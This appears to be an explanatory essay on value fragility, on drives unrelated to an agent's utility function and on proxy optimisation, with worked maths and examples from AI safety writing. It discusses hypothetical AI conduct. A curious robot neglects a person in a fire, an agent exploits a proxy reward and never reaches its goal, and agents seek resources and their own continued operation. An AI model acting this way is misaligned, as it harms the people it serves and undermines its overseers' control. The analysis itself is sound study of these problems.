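# Value fragility and whether a drive uncorrelated with one's utility function can be bad

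## What is a drive, and for whom can it be bad?

A drive is an agent's tendency, produced by evolution, design or training, to pursue something such as food, company or novelty for its own sake. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a robot that could save him from a fire. The robot cares about his welfare but is also intensely curious about how people behave when they are on fire, so it is torn between rescuing him and watching what he does.

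The robot's curiosity has no particular connection with Byrnes's welfare, for good or ill, so it looks neutral. Whether such a drive really is neutral, and when pursuing it does little harm or a great deal, are questions for both the theory of value and the design of artificial agents. People easily misunderstand one another on these questions because "utility", "bad" and "uncorrelated" each have several senses.

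### Utility functions, drives and proxies

In decision theory an agent is anything capable of deliberation and action, usually a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds a utility function from such an agent's preferences. Suppose these preferences are complete, meaning that of any two options the agent considers at least one no worse than the other. Suppose they are also transitive, meaning that if the agent considers B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it considers C at least as good as A. Then any finite set of options has a utility function u, which assigns each option a number so that u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when the agent considers B at least as good as A.

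Numbers that only preserve the order of someone's preferences don't measure how far apart the options are, so decision theorists ask about lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. On a scale that puts Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is then at 3/4. The zero and the unit of the scale are still arbitrary, so no option has an absolute utility, and calling a drive bad always means that it leads to something worse than a stated alternative. We also can't add the utilities of two people without further assumptions, so a drive's harm to one agent does not simply cancel against its benefit to another.

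U is a function that ranks states of the world by how good they are according to a specified agent's considered values.

D stands for a drive or, in numerical contexts, for the degree to which a state satisfies it. Byrnes's *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* ties drives to reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Innate drives correspond to components of the reward function, and they are the root cause of some things being attractive or repellent in themselves. "I want to get out of debt" is an explicit goal rather than a drive in this sense, and it arises from drives combined with what the agent has learned about the world.

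Philosophers call a thing terminal if an agent wants it for its own sake and instrumental if the agent wants it as a means to something else. Curiosity can be either. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* argues that people conflate curiosity as a pleasure worth having for itself, curiosity as an evolved mechanism, and the behaviour that curiosity produces, such as noticing a surprise and staying with it until one has an explanation. An agent may need the behaviour without having the drive. Similarly, a robot fetching coffee has reason to avoid trucks because it couldn't fetch the coffee if one hit it, and it can work this out without fearing death.

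A drive and an instrumental motive can produce the same behavior for a long time, until the activity stops serving a further goal. An inventor who looks for surprises only because they help her build a better solar cell will lose interest in surprises that have no bearing on solar cells. If she has a drive for surprise, she will keep looking for them, even though this delays her work on the solar cell.

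A proxy is a quantity that someone optimises in place of the true utility function. A school that wants its pupils to learn, and rewards teachers for exam results, is using exam results as a proxy for learning. A drive D need not be a proxy for anything, but when an agent maximises U + D, the sum is a proxy for U. How much this matters depends in part on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly a process selects states that score high on its target. Taking the best of ten million options exerts far more pressure than taking the best of ten. The thesis of value fragility combines these two ideas. It is the claim that intense optimisation for slightly wrong values yields a world of little worth by the right ones.

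### Bad by whose values?

A drive may be bad by the considered values of the agent who has it. Suppose a man stays up until three reading about shipwrecks the night before an interview for a job he very much wants. He sees nothing wrong with reading about shipwrecks, but if he thought it over calmly, he would rather have slept.

A drive may instead be bad by the values of whoever designed the agent. This is the usual worry about artificial systems, and it does not require any conflict inside the system. In an example from *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021), you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI system buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. That valuation does not make the system inconsistent, and the system has no reason of its own to change. But you and it together could have done better, and you have a reason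 to alter it.

Finally, a drive may be bad for some other agent, who neither has the drive nor built the thing that has it. A child takes her neighbour's radio apart because she is curious about what is inside. She may think the afternoon well spent, both then and in retrospect, and she has no designer whose intentions she could frustrate, but her curiosity is bad for the neighbour, who has lost a radio.

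In the burning house, these can occur together or separately. The robot's curiosity is bad by its own values if it would, on reflection, put the rescue first, and bad by its makers' values if they built it to save people. Byrnes stands to lose regardless of what the robot and its makers value, even if the makers wanted a machine for studying fires. So the curiosity could be harmless for the robot and still be bad for the others.

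### Is every motive already part of the utility function?

One objection is that no drive can be bad by an agent's own values, because whatever moves an agent is one of the things it wants. If the robot stays to watch, it must have valued watching more than rescuing. On this view, curiosity was always part of the robot's utility function, with exactly the weight its behavior shows, so acting on it can't be bad by the robot's own values.

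The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference in terms of choice and so do without mental states. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes this as a reversal of the classical theory, which derives choices from preferences. The theory of revealed preference starts from choices and treats the preference ordering as a formal way of representing them.

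The objector can fit a utility function to any behaviour by describing the options finely enough. Suppose a visitor who can either stay for tea or go home stays for tea. On his next visit the host offers tea or cocaine, and he leaves at once. No single ranking of tea, cocaine and home fits both choices, but the objector can reply that tea with a host who offers cocaine is a different option from tea with one who does not. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Grace, who takes the argument from the AI researcher Rohin Shah, applies it to a creature that lies twitching on the ground. If we assign 1 to whatever the creature does in each situation and 0 to anything else, the creature is maximising its utility perfectly.

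This objection shows that we can always write down a utility function that fits an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent would recognise that function as a statement of what it cares about. If every possible course of conduct maximises some utility function, then saying that an agent maximised one rules out nothing and does not show that the agent did well. On this account, the man who read about shipwrecks succeeded, and he would also have succeeded if he had gone to bed.

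The economist Amartya Sen made a closely related complaint in *Rational Fools* (1977), where he used the term "definitional egoism" for the approach that treats people as maximising their own utility in everything they do, except where they are inconsistent. In a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says that economists use a single preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses. Sen doubts that one ordering can do all of this, and he thinks that a person with no use for the distinctions would be "a bit of a fool". The objection about drives depends on ignoring these distinctions, because it uses the ordering that describes choices to settle a question about interests or ideals.

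Grace argues that we can say more about an agent's values than its behaviour shows. Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is there because they like it. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will let the other drive. An observer who records only behaviour would record the same thing for both couples, although the second will probably go somewhere else once they settle the argument. A single agent can have a similar conflict among its own motives. Grace describes an assistant program that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with extra classes they can't attend. Some utility function ranks that sequence first. But if the program's internal workings favour a gym membership,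 a better membership and more money, with weights that shift from one comparison to the next, then it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards.

Inconsistency is not quite the same as having a drive that the agent would disown, which requires a utility function that the agent endorses on reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's definition of "ideally considered preferences", those a person would have after thorough deliberation, with full pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* draws a similar distinction between actual and informed preferences and discusses drug addiction in that context. Addiction is probably the clearest case. An addict's choices reveal a strong preference for the drug, yet he may say, sincerely and with good information, that he wishes he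 did not have that preference. The craving cannot be bad for him if U is inferred from his choices, but it can be ruinous if U is based on what he endorses.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists hold that preferences are judgements that explain choices, not the choices themselves, though revealed preference still has defenders, especially for use in empirical economics. Buchak observes in *Decision Theory* that philosophers have two different interests in the subject: how an agent ought to act, and what action reveals about the agent's mind. A utility function inferred from behaviour may be good enough for prediction, but it is of little help to someone deciding whether to keep a drive or get rid of it.

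This reply is hard to apply, because we can't easily find out what anyone's ideally considered preferences would be, and people may disagree about whether a given drive would survive that reflection. Some drives surely would. A scientist who reflects on her curiosity may decide that she is glad of it and would keep it even where it has drawbacks. The objector is then right that curiosity belongs to her utility function, and an evening she spends on it is not a loss merely because she could have spent it on something else.

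But if curiosity is part of her utility function U, it is correlated with U. Write U = V + wD, where D is her curiosity, w is the positive weight she gives it, and V is everything else she values. If V and D are uncorrelated, the covariance of U and D is w times the variance of D, which is positive whenever D varies. So the objector has replaced the original case with a different one. The hard cases are those in which D motivates the agent but is not part of the relevant U.

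Philosophers disagree about whether machines can have preferences. Some hold that preferences are states of mind, which humans and perhaps the higher animals have, and that machines only behave in ways one can describe as choosing. On that view, the robot in the fire may have no considered values for its curiosity to conflict with. Others identify preferences by their causal role in producing behaviour. On this second view, a machine can also have preferences, and those preferences can conflict.

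Neither this dispute nor the objection about motives makes any difference to the designers or to the man in the fire. Even if the robot's utility function includes its curiosity at full weight, and the robot endorses every part of that function and would do the same again, the designers' utility function and Byrnes's still differ from the robot's, and Byrnes still burns.

### Uncorrelated, independent, indifferent

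A drive can be "unrelated" to a utility function in at least three senses, and they have very different consequences.

Two quantities are uncorrelated over a set of states if their covariance is zero, that is, if the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Roughly, no straight line that slopes up or down fits the data better than a flat one. Uncorrelated quantities can still be tightly related in a nonlinear way. Let D take the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and let U = −D², so that U is −1, 0 and −1. The average of D is 0, and the products of D and U are 1, 0 and −1, which also average 0, so the covariance is zero. Yet an agent that maximises D will choose D = 1, where U is −1, its lowest value. Picking a state at random would be better, since it gives an average U of −2/3.

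D is like the amount of salt in a soup, measured from the right amount. If one soup has too little salt, one has the right amount, and one has too much, the first and last are both spoiled, and saltiness is uncorrelated with quality across the three. But a cook with a drive for salt will always add too much and spoil the soup.

Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. D and U are independent over a set if knowing the level of one gives no information about the level of the other. In the soup example, D determines U, so the two are not independent. When D and U are independent, an agent that selects purely for high D can expect the average U of the set, the same as it would get from a random draw. People often show that a drive is uncorrelated with U and then mistakenly reason as if it were independent.

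Unlike these two statistical notions, indifference concerns an agent's preferences. An agent is indifferent between two options if it considers each at least as good as the other, and it is indifferent to D if it is indifferent between any two states that differ only in D. For example, a mushroom picker may be indifferent to colour, so she does not mind whether she gets a red mushroom or a brown one if they are equally safe and equally good to eat. But if most of the red mushrooms in her wood are poisonous, redness is correlated with harm there, and a picker with a passion for red is in danger. Independence without indifference is also possible. Running a heater makes a house more comfortable in January and less comfortable in July. Over an equal mix of the two months, whether the heater is on gives no information about whether the house is comfortable, so the two are independent, but the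 people in the house are not indifferent to the heater in either month.

Correlation also requires a utility function in which the distances between values are meaningful, as they are when utility is derived from preferences over lotteries. Let D be −2, −1, 1 and 2 in four equally likely states, and let U be 1, −2, 2 and −1. The covariance is zero. Raising the best state's U from 2 to 5 leaves the ranking of the four states unchanged but makes the covariance 3/4. If we know only how an agent ranks outcomes, saying that a drive is uncorrelated with its utility will often have no definite meaning.

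Zero correlation and independence hold only for a particular set of states with particular probabilities. Redness goes with poison in the mushroom picker's wood, but it may not in another. The heater's independence from comfort disappears if only July is considered. With U = −D², the correlation between D and U becomes −1 if the state D = −1 is left out, and +1 if D = 1 is left out instead. Even with all three states included, making D = 1 twice as likely as each of the others makes the covariance negative. Indifference to D also needs a stated range, since someone may not care about a few degrees of warmth but care very much about fifty. This matters for any agent that acts on its drive, because its actions change which states come about, and a correlation of zero among the states observed beforehand may not hold among the states it produces.

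## Why would a drive unrelated to an agent's values cost it anything?

Suppose a hungry tourist in a strange town always turns down the street with the bluest doors. Blue doors have nothing to do with good food, so she will sometimes find a better restaurant than if she had walked straight on, and sometimes a worse one. Other unrelated drives may seem to work the same way. The states they push an agent towards are as likely to be good as bad, so one might expect the gains and losses to cancel.

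This naive view is right about the tourist if she has no better way to choose a street and isn't in a hurry. But many agents do have a better way to choose, and nearly all have other things to do with their time.

### Compared with what?

Suppose the world can be arranged in a thousand ways. One arrangement is worth 100 by the agent's utility function U and the other 999 are worth nothing, so the average is 0.1. The agent also has a drive D that is independent of U. If it moves the world to the arrangement that best satisfies D, its expected utility is the average, 0.1, as the naive view predicts. But if the world is already in the valuable arrangement, that move lowers the agent's expected utility from 100 to 0.1, and in 999 cases out of 1,000 it ends up with nothing.

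A piano has more than two hundred tuning pins, each of which can be turned to many different angles. Suppose the owner likes all the pins to point the same way. On average, the arrangements she likes sound no worse than the others, so her preference is unrelated to how well the piano sounds. But nearly all arrangements sound dreadful, so straightening the pins will ruin a piano that is in tune, though it will do no harm to one that is already badly out of tune.

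Suppose an agent's present state has utility u₀ and the average state has utility m. If the agent moves to the state that best satisfies a drive independent of its utility function, it should expect to lose u₀ − m, its whole advantage over a randomly chosen state. Agents usually have this advantage because they or someone else worked for it, and the expected loss is largest when things are already going well.

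The loss also depends on how rare good states are. If 999 of the thousand arrangements are worth 100 and one is worthless, the average is 99.9, and an agent that gives up a good arrangement for the one D favours loses only 0.1 in expectation. Similarly, someone who only cares that his spare room isn't flooded can let his children arrange it as they please.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* makes a similar argument about extreme optimisation. A slightly wrong utility function may correlate with the true one over a small set of options but not over a much larger set. If so, a state's top score on the wrong function is no evidence about its true utility, and we should expect that utility to be average for the whole space. That result would disappoint anyone who would be bored by a random arrangement of matter and energy. Carlsmith does not think the argument is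 airtight, because somebody would have to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. An independent drive is uncorrelated with true utility from the start, so that gap does not arise. But the drive may not remain independent in states that nobody has seen, and the result of very hard selection also depends on how common extreme values of the drive and of utility are.

Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* gives a mathematical form of the idea that gains and losses cancel. Armstrong calls the true utility function U, the proxy that stands in for it V, and the difference between them W, so that U = V + W. Suppose an agent knows V but not W, and considers each possible W exactly as likely as its opposite, −W. The possible errors then cancel in expectation, so the policy with the highest expected V also has the highest expected U. If V differs from U because of some extra drive,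 and nobody has any idea which way the drive points, the difference gives the agent no reason to do anything other than maximise V.

Armstrong points out that people who worry about Goodhart's law do not consider the errors W and −W equally likely. In his example, a factory ought to produce nails, but V counts straight pieces of metal. As a powerful agent takes over more of the world's metal production, V climbs and the number of true nails falls. Under the opposite error, the true utility would be twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. The agent would do very well by that function, but it is hardly a plausible account of what anyone wants from a nail factory. The realistic candidates for the true utility U are those on which maximising V does worse than some ordinary default policy. For any such U, an agent that switches from the default to maximising V loses more in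 W than it gains in V, so the errors no longer cancel.

One commenter on *All I know is Goodhart* says that Goodhart's law affects us because our utility is already unusually high for our universe, so random changes tend to lower it. Another replies by imagining a universe where the only valuable thing is seeing red, and red is hard to find. People there have little to lose, but if they build a machine to show them red forever and make one mistake in describing the task, it may show red to itself instead.

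The two readers use different baselines. The people who want to see red lose almost nothing compared with their present state, but nearly everything compared with what a correctly instructed machine would have done for them. The second comparison is usually the relevant one for a designer deciding whether to include a drive, since the alternative is the same agent without the drive.

### Two purposes and one budget

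The tourist's drive could also be bad for her if it took up time she needed. For example, suppose a gardener puts one, two or three buckets of water a day on her vegetables and one, two or three in an ornamental pond. She chooses the two amounts separately, and all nine combinations are equally common, so the amounts are independent. During a dry summer, she has exactly four buckets a day and uses them all. Every extra bucket in the pond then means one fewer for the vegetables, so the correlation between the two amounts becomes −1.

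In the spring she had at least six buckets a day, so the pond and the vegetables did not conflict. Someone who watched her only then would have been wrong to conclude that they didn't conflict in the summer either.

An agent can also create the shortage itself by pursuing a drive without limit. Suppose the gardener has ten buckets of water a day and uses four on the vegetables and three on the pond, leaving three in the tank. She can add those three to the pond without affecting the vegetables. But if her liking for the pond has no limit, she will want a fourth, which she must take from the vegetables. Nothing about the first three additions would show that this will happen. Some theorems about proxies that omit part of what a person values also rely on this kind of competition for resources.

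Comparing agents with different budgets can be even more misleading. Suppose that one gardener has two buckets of water and another has ten, and each divides her water equally between her vegetables and a pond. Each could have watered her vegetables twice as much if she had not wanted a pond. But the garden with the fuller pond also has the better-watered vegetables, so someone who compared only these two gardens might conclude that ponds are good for vegetables.

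Drives probably compete with an agent's other goals for time more often than for any other resource. The man who read about shipwrecks the night before his interview could have slept during those hours. The robot in the burning house has only a minute or two, and it can't stand back to watch Byrnes while it carries him out. If a second camera on its back let it film the fire on the way to the door, its curiosity would harm him much less.

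When a resource is fixed, every unit an agent uses for the drive is one it can't use for its values, but the utility it loses depends on how much that unit would have added. If the vegetables already have as much water as they can use, the agent can pour the next bucket into the pond without losing any utility.

### Why a drive for almost anything is a reason to seek resources

The gardener so far has had a fixed supply of water, but an agent with a drive often has a reason to get more resources. An agent that likes collecting facts can collect more of them with more money, instruments and computing power, and it can't collect any after someone switches it off. The same holds for an agent that likes building towers or listening to music. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek many of the same means, including resources and their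 own continued operation. For example, a robot fetching coffee has reason to keep clear of trucks, because it can't deliver the coffee if one destroys it. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* similarly treats knowledge as something an agent needs to reach difficult targets of any kind.

A drive can interfere with other goals even when its object is unrelated to them, because pursuing it takes resources that those goals also need. For example, a machine that likes prime numbers needs electricity and hardware that people also use, even though its drive may seem harmless because prime numbers are not made of anything.

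A drive unrelated to an agent's values can benefit the agent if it leads the agent to acquire more resources. A scholar who takes on more paid work because she wants rare books can spend some of the money on her children's education, which she values more. Her children may then be better off than if she had never cared about books. Other agents may be worse off, because the extra resources may come from them. In the discussion under *All I know is Goodhart*, one commenter suggests that pursuing one utility function is generally bad for others, since they compete for the same resources. Another replies that this is true across different agents, but that a single agent with plenty of resources could use them for either purpose.

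Not every drive gives an agent a lasting reason to keep running or gather resources. An agent that only wants to finish one crossword has a reason to keep running until it fills in the last square, but none afterwards. An agent with a drive to be switched off has a reason to stop at once. More generally, an agent's reason to gather resources is only as strong as the difference they would make to satisfying its drive, so an agent whose curiosity lasts ten minutes has little reason to acquire a power station.

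### How much can a weighted drive cost?

The agent with a thousand arrangements followed its drive and ignored its values, but most agents give some weight to each. In the simplest model, such an agent maximises U + λD, where λ is a positive number. With λ = 0.1, the agent will give up to a tenth of a unit of U for each extra unit of D.

It turns out that the loss in U has a limit. Let a be the state with the highest U among all those the agent can reach, and let b be the state that it chooses. Since the agent chooses b, the sum must be at least as high at b as at a:

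U(b) + λD(b) ≥ U(a) + λD(a).

Rearranging this gives

U(a) − U(b) ≤ λ[D(b) − D(a)].

The left side is the agent's loss in U. The difference in the square brackets can't exceed the range of D, which is the gap between its highest and lowest values over the states the agent can reach. The loss is therefore at most λ times this range.

This proof holds whether or not D and U are correlated, so it covers a drive directly opposed to U as well as one that usually helps. If D runs from 0 to 1 over the thousand arrangements and λ = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1. Leaving the valuable arrangement would lose the agent 100, so it will stay there whatever values D assigns within that range. It would have no reason to move unless λ were at least 100.

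We can't tell from λ alone whether a drive is weak, because the unit of U is arbitrary. If we rescale U so that the valuable arrangement is worth 1 instead of 100, the same agent has a λ of 0.001. We can judge the drive's strength by comparing λ times the range of D with the differences in U at stake.

The limit also applies only to the utility function in the sum. If the robot maximises its makers' U plus a small multiple λ of its own curiosity, its makers lose at most λ times the range of that curiosity, but the calculation doesn't limit Byrnes's losses if his welfare is not part of their U.

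### Is the problem approximation or generalisation?

The sum U + λD is a proxy for U, and a similar limit holds for any proxy. If a proxy differs from U by at most ε in every state, an agent that maximises the proxy loses at most 2ε of U. In the worst case, the proxy is ε too low at the best state and ε too high at the state the agent chooses, so the two states differ in U by 2ε.

The limit for a weighted drive is a special case of this one. Adding a constant to D doesn't change the agent's choices, so we can shift D until its highest and lowest values are equally far from zero. The sum U + λD then differs from U by at most half of λ times the range of D, and doubling this gives the earlier limit.

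If small errors can only do small harm, the damage associated with Goodhart's law must come from errors that are large somewhere. This is a central point in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about training AI systems on people's ratings of outcomes. One speaker says that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. The speaker would accept a proxy that is slightly wrong everywhere, but thinks human ratings are dangerous because they are nearly right in some situations and wildly wrong in others.

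The other speaker is not convinced at first. At twenty, they decided to maximise the number of pages they read per day, and predictably shifted to lighter books that were faster to read. The metric seems simply to have been an imperfect measure of what they valued, since light books were not a new domain to which it had failed to generalise.

The example is good, but it is consistent with the mathematics. Page counts may have been a fair measure of worthwhile reading among the books this person used to choose, but they had always been a very bad measure for light novels, so the error was never small everywhere. It began to matter when the reader started choosing books by their page counts. "Generalisation" is perhaps a misleading word for this, since it suggests that the problem must arise in unfamiliar cases. The speaker then accepts that the dangerous cases are those in which a model is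 far from the truth in some region.

The error also doesn't have to be small in every state, because the proof uses only the best state and the one the agent chooses. As the first speaker in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* notes, a proxy can sometimes be more inaccurate where both it and the true function give very low values. It doesn't matter much whether a guidebook gives a terrible restaurant one star or none, because nobody who follows the guidebook will eat there. But we often can't tell in advance which states an agent will be able to choose. The second speaker makes this point about powerful AI systems, whose new abilities may open up options nobody had thought of, and concludes that we need a model that is roughly right everywhere.

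In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful and suggests that such harm makes decision theory hard to apply. One of his examples is step count as a measure of health. Among people who walk between two and twelve thousand steps a day, more steps probably go with better health. But a man who walks all night on a broken ankle takes more steps than any of them and damages his health.

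An added drive can go wrong in the same way even if neither the drive nor its weight changes. Suppose D is the number of new facts an agent learns and λ is 0.1. While the agent can learn at most ten facts, λD is never more than 1, which is negligible if U varies by hundreds. Once the agent can learn a million facts, λD can reach 100,000. The proxy approximated U well over the states the agent could reach at first, but it does so very poorly over the states the agent can reach now.

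### Three ways of dividing a budget

The actual loss, as opposed to its upper limit, depends on how U responds to resources. Suppose the agent has a budget R and spends x on what it values and R − x on the drive. Each unit spent on the drive satisfies it equally, so D = R − x. The agent chooses x to maximise U + λ(R − x), so it keeps spending on what it values as long as the next unit adds more than λ to U.

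Suppose first that U = x, so U also rises by the same amount with every unit. Each unit is worth 1 if the agent spends it on U and λ if it spends it on D. With λ below 1, the agent spends its whole budget on U and the drive causes no loss. With λ above 1, it spends the whole budget on D, leaving U at 0. A designer who tried weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 would find no loss, but would lose the entire budget at 1.01. At that weight the limit we proved is 1.01R and the actual loss is R, so in bad cases the limit is close to exact.

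The second case is U = ln x, the natural logarithm of x. A small increase in x raises U by about 1/x per unit, so each unit adds less than the one before but always adds something. With λ = 0.1, the agent puts units into U until x reaches 10, where U is 2.30, and gives the rest to the drive. It could have reached a U of 4.61 if R is 100, or 9.21 if R is 10,000, but in both cases it stays at 2.30, the same as if it had only 10 units.

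With a budget of 8, the same agent would spend everything on U, because every unit would be worth more than 0.1 there. It would behave exactly like an agent without the drive, so a trial with a small budget would not reveal the drive. If we reduce λ a hundredfold to 0.001, the agent spends its first 1,000 units on U, so it loses nothing with a budget of 100 but still loses 2.30 with a budget of 10,000. In this case the loss is ln(λR) whenever λR is greater than 1, so a designer who wants to keep the loss constant has to lower λ in inverse proportion to the budget R.

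Finally, let U = 1 − e^(−x), which rises quickly towards 1 and then hardly changes. Drinking water is something like this for a person, since the first few litres of the day matter enormously and the hundredth doesn't matter at all. With λ = 0.1 the agent spends 2.30 units on U, which brings U to 0.90. It could have brought U almost exactly to 1, so it loses about 0.1, whether its budget is 100 or 10,000.

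| U | Budget R | Spent on U | U reached | Highest possible U | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| x | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| ln x | 100 | 10 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| ln x | 10,000 | 10 | 2.30 | 9.21 | 6.91 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 100 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 10,000 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Every row of the table uses λ = 0.1. In the last row, the agent spends more than 99.9% of its resources on the drive and still gets nine tenths of what it could have got from U. So the share of resources an agent spends on a drive is a poor measure of how much the agent loses because of it. It may be a much better measure of how much other agents lose, since they could have used the 9,997.7 units.

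### When is a drive cheap?

Giving the drive a low weight is the obvious way to limit the harm it does, but it is easy to misjudge what counts as low. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a small environment with three states, in which a modest-looking reward leads to the worst possible outcome. A common state gives no reward and usually takes the agent a long time to leave. An intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step. A goal state gives a large reward M and then sends the agent back to the common state. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and it must keep cycling through the three states to earn the highest average reward.

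Marklund and colleagues then change the reward in the intermediate state from −1 to M/20 and leave the other rewards unchanged. The agent can stay in that state indefinitely. If leaving the common state takes long enough, staying in the intermediate state now earns more reward per step than cycling through the states, so the agent stops just before the goal and never enters it. Under the original reward function, it gets −1 at every step, which is the lowest average any policy can get.

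Suppose, for example, that M is 1,000 and a full round takes 1,000 steps. The best policy then earns an average of about 1 per step by the original reward. The altered reward for the intermediate state is 50 per step, which is small next to the 1,000 that the agent gets at the goal but about 50 times that average. The agent could lose at most about 2 per step, the difference between the best average and the worst. The change to the reward is 51 per step, far more than the agent could lose, so the limit of λ times the range of D gives no useful protection.

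Marklund and colleagues are concerned with designers who reward a means as if it were an end, so the extra reward in their example is related to the goal. But the arithmetic would be the same if the agent wanted to stay in the intermediate state for an unrelated reason. A small reward that the agent can collect at every step may outweigh a large one that it can collect only occasionally, so a designer has to compare the totals that U and D can reach over time. Their theorem covers only the environment in their example, although they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in much worse ones on the way.

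A drive also does little harm if D has a narrow range. If D can't rise by more than 1 in total and λ is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.1 however large the agent's budget becomes. The loss is even smaller if the agent satisfies the drive early and then stops wanting more. In the logarithmic case, suppose D counts only the first 5 units the agent spends on it. An agent with a budget of 100 then spends 5 units on the drive and 95 on U, and its loss falls from 2.30 to 0.05. With a budget of 10,000, the loss falls from 6.91 to 0.0005. The loss shrinks as the budget grows because the drive still takes only 5 units, whereas the unlimited drive took every additional unit.

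Carlsmith considers whether human selfishness might satiate, so that people would want only so much for themselves and their families and would devote the rest to more impartial values. He regards this as a convenient empirical hypothesis that needs support. He also asks whether, if satiation does help, we could give AI systems values that satiate too. One difficulty is that an agent may be unsure whether it has had enough. A man who only wants his stove to be off can satisfy this desire by turning one knob, but he may still go back repeatedly to check.

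A drive doesn't reduce U if the agent can satisfy it without using anything the agent needs to pursue U. This happens, for example, when the drive only decides between options that are equally good by U. A postman who can take either of two equally short routes loses nothing by choosing the one with more cats. He loses time if he takes a longer route because there might be kittens on it.

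## What does the claim that value is fragile say?

An unrelated drive does an agent little harm if the states it leads to are nearly as good as the best one. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this condition does not hold for human values. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality, including the standards by which people revise their morals.

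He would be happy with a galaxy full of beings who look nothing like us and enjoy things we could never understand, and he thinks the future will look like that if things go right. But he expects most other goals to lead to a dull future. His usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that always does whatever leads to the most paperclips, and so fills the universe with them.

### One missing component

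Yudkowsky describes three minds that have nearly all of human values. One lacks only boredom, so it finds a single excellent experience and replays it forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third makes real discoveries but places no value on conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible.

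He calls such an omission a "single blow" that shatters all value. He thinks more than one possible omission would do this on its own, though not every omission would.

The claim is partly about how the components of value combine. Suppose a school cook has ten hours a week to divide between improving her dishes and learning new ones. If the value of her menu is the sum of the hours spent on each, every division gives 10, so a cook with no interest in variety does no harm by spending all ten hours on improvement. If the value is the product, the best menu comes from an even split and is worth 5 × 5 = 25. The cook with no interest in variety serves the same excellent shepherd's pie every night, which the pupils no longer want to eat, and her menu is worth 10 × 0 = 0.

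Yudkowsky's examples work if value is more like the product. Some people think it isn't. Carlsmith reports that several of his friends would endorse repeating the best experience forever, or living among pleasant illusions, though he adds that his social circles are unusual. By these friends' values, Yudkowsky's first two minds would produce a very good future.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent machine would not change its goals just because they led to endless repetition. Such repetition is pointless by human standards, which the machine does not have. A paperclip maximiser that considered valuing variety would find that this led to fewer paperclips. In his view, valuable things come about because something that values them works to create them, and an agent that lacks a value altogether has no reason to restore it.

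### Would a good explorer get bored anyway?

Yudkowsky had argued eleven days earlier, in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), that an efficient explorer would not behave like a bored human. He was rejecting the argument that boredom seems to be the value a capable agent is most likely to have anyway, because every agent has to divide its effort between exploiting what it knows and exploring. An agent that always repeats the best action it knows will never find a better one.

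Suppose someone will eat a thousand dinners in a town with ten restaurants, and all she wants is the best food. She might try each restaurant four times, then order the same dish at the best one for the remaining 960 nights. Exploring is worthwhile only while she has enough dinners left to benefit from what she finds, so she does it early and then stops. A person with ordinary human boredom would keep trying other places, even if the food were slightly worse, because she also wants variety.

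Yudkowsky expects a paperclip maximiser to behave like the first diner. At first it would think a lot about better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As further thought yielded less, it would think less and make more paperclips, using the best method it had found. It could do much of its exploration by comparing methods through reasoning, without trying them.

On his account, evolution gave us boredom because it made our ancestors explore, but we now want novelty for its own sake. Some work in cognitive science fits this history. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Geana, Wilson and colleagues (2016) propose that boredom is an adaptive signal for managing the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. They also think seeking information is so fundamental to long-term reward that we may have come to value it for its own sake.

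Human boredom also depends on what we count as repetition. We don't get bored with breathing or with learning from evidence in general, but we would get bored with playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* for ever, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time. Yudkowsky suggests that we want novelty at a level between these, where we still have something to learn. Aliens who were content with new colours would seem to us to be repeating themselves, and aliens who got bored much more easily than we do might see no reason to look at more than one day of one human life. So an agent might have a form of boredom that did nothing to make the future interesting to us.

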